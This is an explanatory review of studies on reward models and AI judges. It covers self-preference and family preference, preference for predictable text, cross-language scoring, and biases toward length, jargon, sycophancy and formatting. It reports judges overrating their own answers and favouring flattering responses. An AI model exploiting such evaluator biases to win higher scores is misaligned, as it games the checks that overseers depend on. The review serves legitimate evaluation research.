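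Some researchers go further and read a reward directly from a language model, without any comparisons. For each possible next token a after a text s, the model computes a raw score, or logit, f(s,a), and converts it into a probability. *LC-ERD* (2026) assumes that the training text was written by an expert maximising an unknown reward. Under that assumption, it proves that the logit acts as a Q-function, the total reward expected after choosing that token, so one can work backwards from the logits to a reward for each token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this an endogenous reward and notes that it requires near-optimal training text. Text from the internet hardly meets that condition.

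The algebra shows what such a reward measures. Let V(s) be the log of the sum of exp f(s,a) over all tokens a. Then the log-probability of a token is f(s,a) − V(s), and its endogenous reward is f(s,a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text after adding the token. So

reward of a token = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When this is summed over a response, the V terms cancel except the first, which depends only on the prompt, and the last, which is zero once the response has ended. The endogenous rewards of two complete answers to the same prompt therefore differ only by the difference in their total log-likelihoods. If the two answers about boiling water are equally good and have 15 tokens each, with mean log-likelihoods of −1.2 and −2.0, the textbook wording scores 12 nats higher. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap to odds of more than 160,000 to 1 in its favor.

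### Do reward models favour the style of particular models?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rewards rise when a response is more typical of one language model than of others. The values study and the theory don't measure how a reward model's scores for ordinary responses change with the responses' likelihood, but this test comes closer.

They took 2,400 user prompts, each with two responses written by a mix of 24 language models, and scored the responses with five reward models. For each of ten instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they calculated the log-likelihood of every response and divided it by the number of bytes, because the families cut text into tokens differently. They then subtracted the median value for the other nine models and correlated the difference with the reward.

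Subtracting the panel's median from Llama's score is meant to remove general predictability. Suppose Llama assigns the textbook answer about boiling water −0.30 nats per byte and the unusual wording −0.50, while the panel's medians are −0.32 and −0.52. The textbook answer is far more predictable, but the difference is +0.02 for both. Text stands out only if Llama assigns it a higher likelihood than the other models do.

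The differences fully exclude general predictability only if it affects all the models equally. A weak model might score the two answers −0.40 and −0.70. Its differences would be −0.08 and −0.18, and the textbook answer would look typical of that model only because the model is worse at predicting unusual text.

| Reward model | Mean absolute correlation | With Qwen2.5-7B | With its own starting model | Lowest |
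| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllenAI, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | not in panel | −0.23 |

The average correlations are weak, at about 0.1, but individual values range from −0.23 to +0.37. The correlations persisted when Fein and colleagues changed the panel, the type of correlation and the unit of length.

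All five reward models have their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, which none of them started from. If reward models inherited a preference for their starting model's own text, the highest values should be in the fourth column instead. The two Qwen3 reward models correlate with their own starting models no more strongly than the other reward models do. Among the four newer reward models, the two built on Llama 3.1 8B have the least similar sets of ten correlations (the two sets correlate at 0.54, against 0.70 to 0.92 for the other pairs). DeBERTa's correlations are as large as the rest, even though it is an older kind of network that does not generate text and so has no next-token probabilities to pass on.

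Something other than the starting model must therefore produce most of the pattern. Fein and colleagues suggest that the preference data is responsible, since it contains a lot of text by these model families. Response quality could also explain the pattern, because the test does not control for it and Qwen2.5-7B may be good at predicting competent answers. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whose reward levels are arbitrary, so part of the correlation could come from the prompts. The test shows that rewards vary with model-specific likelihood, but not why they do or whether this is an error.

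### What shared lineage does

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that ancestry also matters in practice, when reward models are used to train another model. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an instruction-tuned model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models. The model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. Reasonably accurate reward models from its own lineage raised the score to about 60.3, which is what a DPO-trained version scored. Reward models with a different starting point did significantly worse, and several with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the model at all.

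This result reflects a shared history after pretraining, so it tells us little about what reward models inherit from a base model. The mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same base model as Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B) and differs from Tulu in its later training. The result may resemble an inherited preference for familiar text. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to model style might explain part of it, and they report that reward models on the benchmark also ranked responses from their own lineage slightly higher.

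The mismatched reward models also did not seem to misjudge Tulu's writing in general. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 Tulu responses to each prompt, benchmark scores predicted success well (a correlation of 0.87), whatever the lineage. The problem appeared only when training changed Tulu's responses. Perhaps a reward model from another lineage scores the new text less reliably, but the experiments do not test this.

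Reward models also inherit abilities from their base models, which is usually welcome. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong in mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama-based reward models ten times their size.

### When less likely languages score higher

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. The less text a language has on the web, the higher its scores tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.81). Greek had the highest average and English the lowest. One reward model gave an objectionable response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. If reward models generally favored likely text, they should instead give higher scores in languages that their starting models know well.

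Zhou and colleagues connect this to likelihood. They calculated each response's total log-likelihood under the starting model and found that languages whose responses had lower totals had higher average scores. Taken at face value, this result implies a negative α.

There was a good reason to use totals. Tokenizers split less common languages into more pieces, so the same sentence has more tokens in Hebrew than in English, and dividing by the number of tokens can hide how hard it is for the model to predict. But the published figures suggest that the totals mostly reflect the number of tokens. Under one of the Llama-based starting models, the average total is −9,441 nats for Hebrew and −3,603 for English, a ratio of 2.6. The averages per token are almost equal, at −33.97 and −33.52, which implies about 278 tokens in Hebrew and 107 in English, also a ratio of 2.6.

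The per-token averages are implausible. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would average −11.8 nats, so −33 is far worse than blind guessing. Something probably went wrong in the calculation, and these totals are a poor measure of how predictable the text was. The Gemma-based totals are much smaller in magnitude, at −559 to −954, and may be sound. They also show less probable text tending to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.51), though token counts could contribute there too.

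The study's design also fits a different explanation. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse response from each pair in the benchmark. A reward model that is weaker in Ukrainian than in English may miss the flaws in a bad answer and give it a middling score instead of a very low one. This would raise the averages for unfamiliar languages even if the model had no bias toward improbable text. Consistent with this, scores varied most in English and least in Persian. If this explanation is right, good answers should score lower in less familiar languages, which would be easy to check.

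Comparing languages also means comparing prompts, because the question changes language along with the answer. A reward model can therefore rank answers correctly in every language and still score some languages higher throughout. The relevant comparison for α is within a language, where Zhou and colleagues found no consistent direction in the relationship between likelihood and score. In the two chat categories, three of the four reward models tended to score likelier responses higher. In reasoning, all four tended to score less likely responses higher. Since these slopes also use total log-likelihood, they may partly reflect how each reward model treats long answers.

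## Do AI judges favour text they find easy to predict?

A reward model replaces the part of the network that predicts the next token, but an AI judge keeps it and uses it to give a verdict. After reading a question, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one, the judge assigns a probability to "A" and to "B". The same network can also assign a probability to each answer's text, so answers it finds likely might well get better verdicts.

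Researchers reached this idea by studying self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to overrate their own answers. Many judges also show family preference, overrating answers from related models. Usually nobody tells the judge which model wrote each answer, so the cause has to be something in the text. A model tends to write text that it finds likely, so a judge that rewards likely text would favour its own answers even without recognising them.

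Most of the studies below measure likelihood under the judge, which has usually had training beyond the base model. Their results apply to the typicality weight α only to the extent that the judge and the base model assign high likelihood to the same text.

### The perplexity explanation of self-preference

In October 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that self-preference is really a preference for text with low perplexity. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people vote between two models' answers to the same question. Eight of the models that wrote those answers also served as judges.

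GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred its opponent's. Errors in the votes could explain part of this gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and in some of the other 12% the voter may have been wrong and GPT-4 right.

The researchers calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers under each judge model. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference, then counted how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each bin. If low-perplexity answers are simply better, the judge and the voters should favour them to a similar degree. In four of the six judges they could test this way, the verdicts depended on perplexity more than the human votes did. The same was true of several Llama models in a follow-up. However,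 random errors in the human votes weaken their measured link to perplexity, so a more consistent judge could show a stronger link even if it favoured likely text no more than people do.

Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same perplexity difference, the same four judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. Every judge also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers. They concluded that the judges' preferences depend on perplexity rather than authorship.

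The evidence for this conclusion is narrow. Four judges fit the explanation, but only two of them, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, showed much self-preference. GPT-4 showed the most, but the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. From reading its verdicts, they suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies, which is a different cause from familiar wording. For example, when asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. As a judge, it preferred this answer to GPT-3.5's plain list, which the human voter had chosen.

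### Self-preference among predictable answers

If perplexity explains self-preference, the bias should disappear when a judge compares its own answers with equally predictable answers from other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with judges that check answers against yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion is a test that a program passes or fails, so the right verdict is known.

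They measured self-preference by taking the criteria that a judge's own answers failed and calculating the share that the judge wrongly marked as met. They divided this by the same share for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs had failed and 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of about 20.

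For nine judges with public weights, the researchers also sorted the answers into quarters by perplexity under the judge. These are the ratios in the most predictable quarter:

| Benchmark | What the judge checks | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | whether programs pass tests | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | instructions such as "no commas" | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

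The LiveCodeBench result is evidence against the perplexity explanation. The HealthBench result is weaker evidence, because the excess is only 3% and could come from differences in predictability within the most predictable quarter of answers. The judges' own answers rarely fell in the less predictable quarters, so they may also be more predictable than the other answers in this one. On IFEval, no self-preference remained.

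Self-recognition separated the answers better than perplexity did. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. This does not prove that recognition causes the bias, because a judge that tends to claim whatever it thinks is good would produce the same split. A third possible explanation, which applies only to problems with right answers, is that a model may misunderstand a problem in the same way when writing a program and when grading one.

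*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges scored identical text differently depending on who they were told had written it. Familiarity with the text cannot explain that difference. In a separate experiment, models made selections instead of writing, which removed their personal style. Self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge.

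Author labels do not always lead a judge to favour its own model. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a Claude judge scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when it was labelled with a rival model's name. These experiments show that beliefs about authorship can affect a verdict, but in most evaluations the judge sees no label.

### Preference for related models

Family preference helps test the role of likelihood because related models write similar text, but the judge is not grading its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

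A judge's support for its own family's answers is a misleading measure of family preference, because it also depends on how good the answers are. Comparing it with the other judges' support helps separate the two. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers, the weakest of the four, 49.7% support, which was 7.6 points more than the 42.1% the other three judges gave them. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, also 7.6 points above the other judges' 54.4%. The two judges therefore favoured their own families equally, although their raw support suggests impartiality for Yi and strong favouritism for Qwen. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

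Awuni and colleagues found that answers from the judge's own model family had a mean log-likelihood of −0.69 under the judge, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. When they added the difference in likelihood between the two answers to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. Other things equal, the judge would prefer an answer with a likelihood advantage of one standard deviation about 54% of the time.

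Likelihood may cause more or less than 61% of family preference. Two models trained on similar data may share standards of good writing as well as habits of phrasing, and the regression cannot show which of these the judge rewards. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also change when researchers add a variable, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. The 61% could also be too low, because the researchers measured likelihood over only the first 400 characters of each answer and may have missed some of its effect.

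Swapping the order of the answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and in 78.8% for Gemma. The researchers scored these cases as ties. This removes the effect of position, but it also removes any family preference in those comparisons, so the lifts may be too low.

### Judging across languages

A judge could favour English because English text is more predictable to it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The judge was told to ignore the language and choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was correct.

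A bare answer from the dataset can have high perplexity merely because the judge would phrase it differently. To reduce this effect, the researchers first recorded how each judge answered the question. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the dataset's answers in that style and calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer.

Perplexity correlated with preference at about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Language had an effect beyond that of perplexity. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge M-Prometheus-14B favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity improved the fit most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

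However, equal perplexity may not mean equal familiarity, because per-token averages can hide how poorly a model knows a language that its tokenizer splits into many pieces. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in measuring perplexity would also make its role look too small and the role of language too large.

### Creativity scores and model-written stories

A preference for predictable text would be especially unwelcome when judging creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared 100 stories by people on Reddit with 100 by five recent language models. Llama 3.3 70B scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, and the researchers used the same model to calculate each story's perplexity. Stories with higher perplexity tended to get lower scores on all eleven dimensions, including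 novelty, originality and surprise.

Much of this correlation could come from the difference between the human and model-written stories. The judge gave every model-written story full marks on six dimensions, including originality and creativity, and gave the human stories lower and more varied marks. If the model-written stories were also more predictable, perplexity and scores would be negatively correlated even if the judge was responding to polish or good grammar. Among the model-written stories alone, perplexity had a very weak *positive* correlation with the judge's scores, although so many perfect marks left little variation to explain.

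People's ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, with the strongest correlation (−0.23) for how effective the story was. But the 115 raters saw no significant difference in creativity between human stories (3.16) and model-written ones (3.27). The judge therefore favoured model-written stories more strongly than the human ratings supported.

Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama was not among the five models that wrote the stories, so a general preference for model-written text is a better explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found such a preference, but detected no extra preference for text from the judge's own model.

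### Does training make judges favour predictable stories?

All these studies examine judges that have finished training. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, testing the model from each stage as both a writer and a judge. OLMo-2 has four public stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT, in which the model imitates example answers), DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr has three: the base model Mistral-7B, SFT and DPO.

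Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The other family's base model then measured each story's surprise, the negative of its mean log-likelihood. Training made the stories more predictable in both families, and nearly all of the change happened during SFT.

To test the models as judges, the researchers showed them two stories and measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. This works even for base models, which cannot reliably follow instructions. Each judge first had to choose an intact story over a copy with its words in random order at least 80% of the time. Without this check, a change in preferences during training might only mean that the model had learned to judge at all.

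Each judge then compared 200 pairs of intact stories written by the other family, and the researchers fitted

P(choose x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held fixed. The table gives b in percentage points per nat.

| Stage | Surprise of its stories | Chooses intact over scrambled: "better" | Chooses intact over scrambled: "more creative" | b, asked which is "better" |
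| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 base | 1.92 nats per token | 100% | 95% | −5.7 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | 97% | 47% | −4.8 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | 98% | 47% | −6.4 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | 98% | 48% | −6.9 |
| Zephyr base | 2.11 nats per token | 97% | 88% | +2.4 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | 88% | 13% | +2.3 |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | 98% | 40% | +7.6 |

The judges changed much less than the writers. By the end of training, OLMo-2's slopes had moved slightly towards predictable stories, and Zephyr's had moved away from them. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, so the researchers also calculated an upper bound on how much the preference for predictable stories could have grown. It is 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 for a pair whose gap in surprise is larger than that of nine in ten pairs.

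The word "creative" caused a more obvious problem. Every trained judge failed the competence check when asked which text was more creative, and Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled story 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it took "creative" to mean "unusual", and nothing is more unusual than words in random order. That is the opposite of a preference for predictable text. (The "better" question also had a flaw, because a slip in the code made it ask for the "more better" response. Two judges retested with correct grammar still passed.)

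The study cannot establish whether the judges favour predictable stories at all. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, and the more predictable story was usually also the one from the later stage. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the regression for OLMo-2's judges, the slopes for the DPO and final stages changed from negative to slightly positive.

A cleaner test needs stories from one model that are equally good but differ in predictability. The researchers tried to produce them with Zephyr's final model in three ways:

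- They asked for a response with a probability below 10%. The stories came out no less predictable than ordinary ones.
- They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. The stories became much less predictable, by 0.77 nats per token, but also worse. In a blind reading of four pairs, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, and the others scored 2, 3, 4 and 4.
- They picked the more and less predictable stories from ordinary samples. The gap was only 0.18 nats, and two of the four less predictable stories they read contained serious breaks in logic.

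They therefore never ran the judges on these pairs. A judge that rejected the less predictable stories could simply have been right.

The results cover two families of small models and very short fiction, some of it cut off mid-sentence. They may not hold for larger judges or for factual answers. The judges never read stories by models from their own family, so the study did not test self-preference.

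### How these findings fit together

The studies can look contradictory, but they estimate different things. The equation for perceived reward, extended with two terms for authorship, shows how:

score = quality + α × mean log-likelihood + s (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a related model wrote it)

A simple correlation between scores and perplexity, like the one in the creativity study, reflects both α and any tendency for likely text to be better. Wataoka et al. and Pombal et al. ask whether s remains after accounting for likelihood, and Awuni et al. ask the same about f. Nik Khah and Bahreini measure whether α changes during training.

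A judge can therefore have a positive α that training never changes. For OLMo-2's base judge, probability fell by 5.7 percentage points per nat of surprise, which corresponds to an α of about 0.23 near even odds. If a judge kept this α throughout training, Nik Khah and Bahreini would find no drift, but an answer from the judge's own model family that was 0.69 nats per token more likely would still beat an equally good rival about 54% of the time. A writer would also benefit if its text became more predictable, even with the judge's α unchanged.

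OLMo-2's base judge was also the only one whose slope on the "better" question clearly differed from zero. This weakly suggests that a preference for likely text could come from pretraining instead of later training, but the evidence is from one small model, and the stories in each pair came from different stages.

### Tests on newer judges

Most of the judges above are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones still show self-preference on some tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Part of this gap comes from the ranking method, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move other models' answers down.

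Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did. That is close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked the answer about second on average. Its self-preference was only 0.02 on the study's separate measure of bias in answer scores, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a stronger control. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for six control judges. This removes any general tendency of AI judges to favour that model more than people do. After this correction, GPT-5 still favoured GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6.

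Results are mixed for agents that carry out tasks. *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, by a margin 0.75 points larger than for other agents on a seven-point scale. Because there were only two judges, part of that difference could come from GPT-5.5. The bias barely changed the agents' ranking. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used automatic checks to test GPT-5.4's verdicts on the use of software tools. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on average, which is within the range for other models' work (−0.024 to +0.034).

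None of these results shows whether likelihood is the cause. Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders see the probabilities their models assign to text, so Pombal and colleagues limited their perplexity test to open models. But researchers could estimate α without the judge's own probabilities by scoring answers with an open base model and then testing whether a frontier judge favours the likelier of two equally good ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with human ratings. The nearest published result, their count for GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, did not control for quality.

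## How much of the effect is really length and style?

Even when two answers are equally good, the one the base model assigns a higher likelihood may also be longer or more neatly laid out. If raters, reward models and AI judges prefer long answers or lists, likelier answers will win more often even if likelihood itself has no effect. A measured typicality weight α can therefore partly or wholly reflect a preference for length or layout.

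### How length changes likelihood

Total log-likelihood nearly always falls as an answer gets longer, but the mean per token often rises. The opening tokens are hard to predict because the preceding text gives little indication of where the answer is going. Later tokens are easier because the topic, the style and many of the words have already appeared. The opening tokens make up a smaller share of a long answer, so they lower its mean less.

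Suppose the opening of an answer costs 8 nats more than the same number of later tokens, and tokens otherwise average −1.0. For an answer of n tokens,

mean log-likelihood = −1.0 − 8/n

The mean is −1.8 at 10 tokens and −1.08 at 100 tokens, so the longer answer counts as clearly more typical even though both answers have the same style.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found an extreme case in which one of OLMo-2's stories was the single word "Silence". Scored on its own, it averaged 6.2 nats of surprise per token, so the scoring model gave each token about a 1 in 500 chance. To fix this, they placed the writing prompt before every story and averaged the surprise over the story's tokens only. This may not remove the whole problem, because even with the prompt, the model still has to predict how the response begins.

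Length distorts the estimate of α whenever raters care about it. Roughly,

α̂ = α + λ × δ

Here λ is how much one unit of log length adds to the perceived reward, and δ is the average increase in log length that goes with a one-nat increase in log-likelihood. Suppose that when one answer is twice as long as the other, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, so λ is about 0.58. If answers with a one-nat advantage in mean log-likelihood are 20% longer on average, δ is about 0.18. Raters with no interest in typicality would then appear to have an α of about 0.11 from length alone.

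With totals, δ is negative, so a preference for long answers makes α̂ too low instead of too high. If the scorer dislikes long answers, both errors reverse.

### Length bias and its reversal

Length bias is an old concern in preference training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) credits *A Long Way to Go* (Prasann Singhal and colleagues, 2023) with finding that response length correlates with the labels in preference datasets. But in the data behind *Peering Through Preferences*, also from 2023, neither human nor AI raters favoured longer answers.

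The table compares average lengths in several datasets, using figures from two papers, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) and *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025). *CHEEMS* introduced two sets of Chinese preference data.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS Arena | people | 192 words | 160 words | +20% |
| CheemsPreference, human part | people | 440 characters | 433 characters | +2% |
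| CheemsBench, open prompts | people | 438 characters | 454 characters | −4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words | +36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words | 175 words | +13% |
| CheemsPreference, AI part | GPT-4o | 458 characters | 394 characters | +16% |

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, were only about three words longer than the rejected ones. These gaps aren't pure bias, since stronger models may write more. The comparison within CheemsPreference is more informative because people and GPT-4o judged answers from the same pool of models, and only GPT-4o's choices were much longer.

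People can still have a marked preference for longer responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. With the prompt and model held fixed, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, so the effect can't be explained by better models writing longer answers. The median response was only 57 words, so people may have welcomed extra length more than usual.

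Some reward models now have the opposite preference. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words on average). The same model then padded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. Each reward model chose between the incorrect answer and either the original or the padded correct answer.

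| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is verbose | Change, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, from Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

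The older DeBERTa model does no better than guessing when the answers have similar lengths. Its 83.7% score comes from a preference for long text, which happens to coincide with the right answer. The four newer models prefer shorter text. On at least a quarter of the problems, the AllenAI model preferred the correct answer when it was concise but switched to the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the bias toward length.

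A grader could reasonably penalize a solution for spending 477 words on a school maths problem, but not enough to prefer a wrong answer. The small model that did the padding might also have added faulty steps, which could explain some of the penalty.

The same newer models look biased *towards* length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, where their rewards rose with response length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, against 0.61 for DeBERTa). But these correlations pool different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the correlations within a prompt averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. Whether a reward model has a length bias, and in which direction, depends on the comparison.

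AI judges also vary in whether they prefer longer or shorter responses. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's regression, training changed the judges' preference for length more clearly than their preference for predictability. When asked which story was "better", OLMo-2's base judge slightly preferred shorter stories, and its length slope went from −0.07 to −0.16 by the end of training. Zephyr's slope went from +0.07 to +0.18, a stronger preference for longer stories. Some of the longest stories stopped mid-sentence, however, so a preference for shorter stories may partly reflect a dislike of missing endings.

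### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate length from everything that tends to come with it. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite that version to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with any side effects of rewriting.

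Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated these pairs. Three people also compared each pair and could declare a tie. For vagueness, the researchers compared the pairs themselves because the questions were about language research.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models and people disagreed least about structure. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. The AI judges stood out on sycophancy, choosing the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people.

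The human majority is a noisy standard for individual pairs. Judging from the published agreement rate, only about one in six verdicts on length was unanimous, compared with more than half for vagueness. Some of the 39.4% therefore reflects close calls that another three people might have decided differently. The overall human preference for the shorter versions is much more reliable than the verdict on any one pair.

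Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn to favour lists and jargon from these imbalances. The training data explains the effect of length less well. Length had about the same correlation with the labels there as in the experiment, where people preferred shorter answers, yet the reward models still tended to favour longer ones. Something else must have contributed, possibly the model they were trained from.

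The proposed fix adds new training pairs. The researchers took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. These pairs train the reward model not to prefer a worse answer just because it contains a list or a run of technical terms. The researchers needed only 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

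| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

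Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so pushing them away from these features probably overcorrected. For length, the fix brought the overall rate of preferring longer answers closer to the human rate, but did not clearly improve the choice of *which* answers should be long. This is unsurprising, because the longer answer loses in every new pair, so the new pairs include no examples where extra length helps.

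Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure likelihood, but their results make it harder to explain all of reward models' biases by typicality. Sweeping generalities are probably easy for a base model to predict, while jargon like "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer to a question about exercise is probably hard. Reward models chose both kinds of answer more often than people did. A positive α could explain why they chose more vague answers, but not why they chose more answers with jargon.

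### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate, because researchers can often delete it without changing the words. For each kind of formatting, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues built 200 pairs by collecting answers that used it and removing it. They then had AI judges and reward models compare the two versions. A scorer unaffected by formatting would choose the formatted version 50% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

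| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, an AI judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, a debiased version of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr, implicit reward from DPO | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

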